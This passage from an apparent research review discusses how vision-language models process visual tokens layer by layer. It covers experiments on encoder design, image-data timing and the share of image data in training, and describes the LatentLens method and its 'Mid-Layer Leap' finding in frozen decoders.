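For several of these recipes, Brown and colleagues measured how much each layer changed the visual tokens, using one minus the cosine similarity between a token's states before and after the layer. They also measured how much attention caption tokens gave to the visual tokens. The models shared a decoder design, data and total computation, so the comparison by depth is unusually well controlled.

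The visual tokens changed mostly in the first few of the 28 layers when the model had a separate encoder, but kept changing through layers 4 to 13 when it had none. When the first eight layers had vision-only weights, the tokens changed mainly in those layers, and caption tokens attended to them more in the layers that followed than in the other models. The pattern was the same a fifth of the way through training.

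How a model encodes its images can therefore change the depth at which the decoder processes them. Adding an encoder made the decoder finish most of its processing of the visual tokens sooner, which counts against the frozen-encoder explanation, because that explanation assumes a better encoder would make visual tokens useful in later layers. But the researchers did not report these measurements for the frozen and updated MetaCLIP encoders, which would test the explanation more directly. A visual token can also stay unchanged for many layers while text tokens continue to attend to it, so only a removal or swapping test could show when the answers stop depending on it.

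### The data mix and the order of training

The same study varied the share of image-text data in the training mixture. Raising it from 10% to 30% increased the average visual score from 41.2 to 43.4 and the score on text and charts from 31.0 to 37.0. Raising it to 50% brought no additional gain.

The timing of the image data had a larger effect. In another set of runs, Brown and colleagues used the same number of image-text examples but introduced them at different points in training. Starting at the first update gave an average of 42.5. Starting after a quarter, half or three quarters of training gave averages of 34.4 to 35.1, and the score on text and charts fell from 32.5 to between 17.0 and 19.4.

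LLaVA-1.5 introduces images only after all of its decoder's text pretraining, which may have limited its use of images. Longer training on images can apparently make up most of any such loss. Brown and colleagues added a new encoder to a language model that had already trained on a trillion text tokens, then continued training for the equivalent of another third of a trillion. The average score reached 48.6, compared with 49.3 for the same recipe with images from the start.

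Under the inheritance explanation, late layers acquire fixed roles during text training, so starting image training late might leave them less involved in processing images. The timing runs would be a good test of this, but Brown and colleagues measured only their accuracy. The layer-by-layer measurements cover models that trained on images from the start.

### Visual tokens inside a frozen language model

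Freezing the decoder is a more direct way to find out what a model inherits from its language training. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) built nine models by pairing each of three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B) with each of three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). They froze both parts and trained only the projector between them, on image descriptions that averaged 167 words. The decoders' weights never changed, so no pattern across their layers can come from training them on short answers.

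Their method, LatentLens, describes a visual token by finding text that produces a similar internal state. The researchers passed 2.99 million short captions through each language model and stored each word's state at eight layers. For a visual token at any layer, they found the five most similar stored states across all eight layers. GPT-5 judged whether any of the five words described the corresponding part of the image. Its judgements agreed substantially with human annotators' judgements.

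By this standard, between 60% and 85% of visual tokens were interpretable at almost every layer in nearly all of the nine models. When the same tokens were projected onto the output vocabulary, fewer than 25% were interpretable in the early layers, though the share rose steeply in later layers in most models. In some earlier studies, visual tokens may therefore have seemed to gain meaning with depth because the studies compared every layer with the output vocabulary, which suits only the last few layers. Training the projector on much shorter captions did not substantially change the result.

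Visual tokens entering the decoder also resembled text states from later layers. In the model combining OLMo-7B with SigLIP, they were most similar to text states from layer 8 of 32. In the model combining Qwen2-7B with SigLIP, visual tokens at every layer were most similar to text states from layer 16 of 28. Krojer and colleagues call this the "Mid-Layer Leap". The exact layers are uncertain because the stored states came from only eight layers, with none between layers 8 and 16 or between 16 and 24.

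The same leap appeared in six released models with very different recipes: LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-NeXT-34B, Molmo-7B-D, Molmo-72B, Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Since the leap also occurs with a frozen decoder, it probably comes from how a projector fits visual features into an existing language model, not from anything specific to LLaVA-1.5's data.

In the nine controlled models, the visual tokens changed very little across the layers. They may already resemble half-processed text when they enter the decoder and so require little updating, which would agree with Brown and colleagues' results for late vision-only weights. Krojer and colleagues described the content of the visual tokens at different depths but did not test whether it affects the answers, so their results do not give a depth profile.

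A removal test on the nine models could measure the inherited part of that profile. Their decoders were not trained on images, so any information horizon would have to come from the language model, the encoder and the projector. LLaVA-1.5's decoder is also still untrained on images after the alignment stage. Testing that checkpoint and the one after the instruction stage, with captions or simple questions that both can handle, would show how far the instruction stage moved the horizon.
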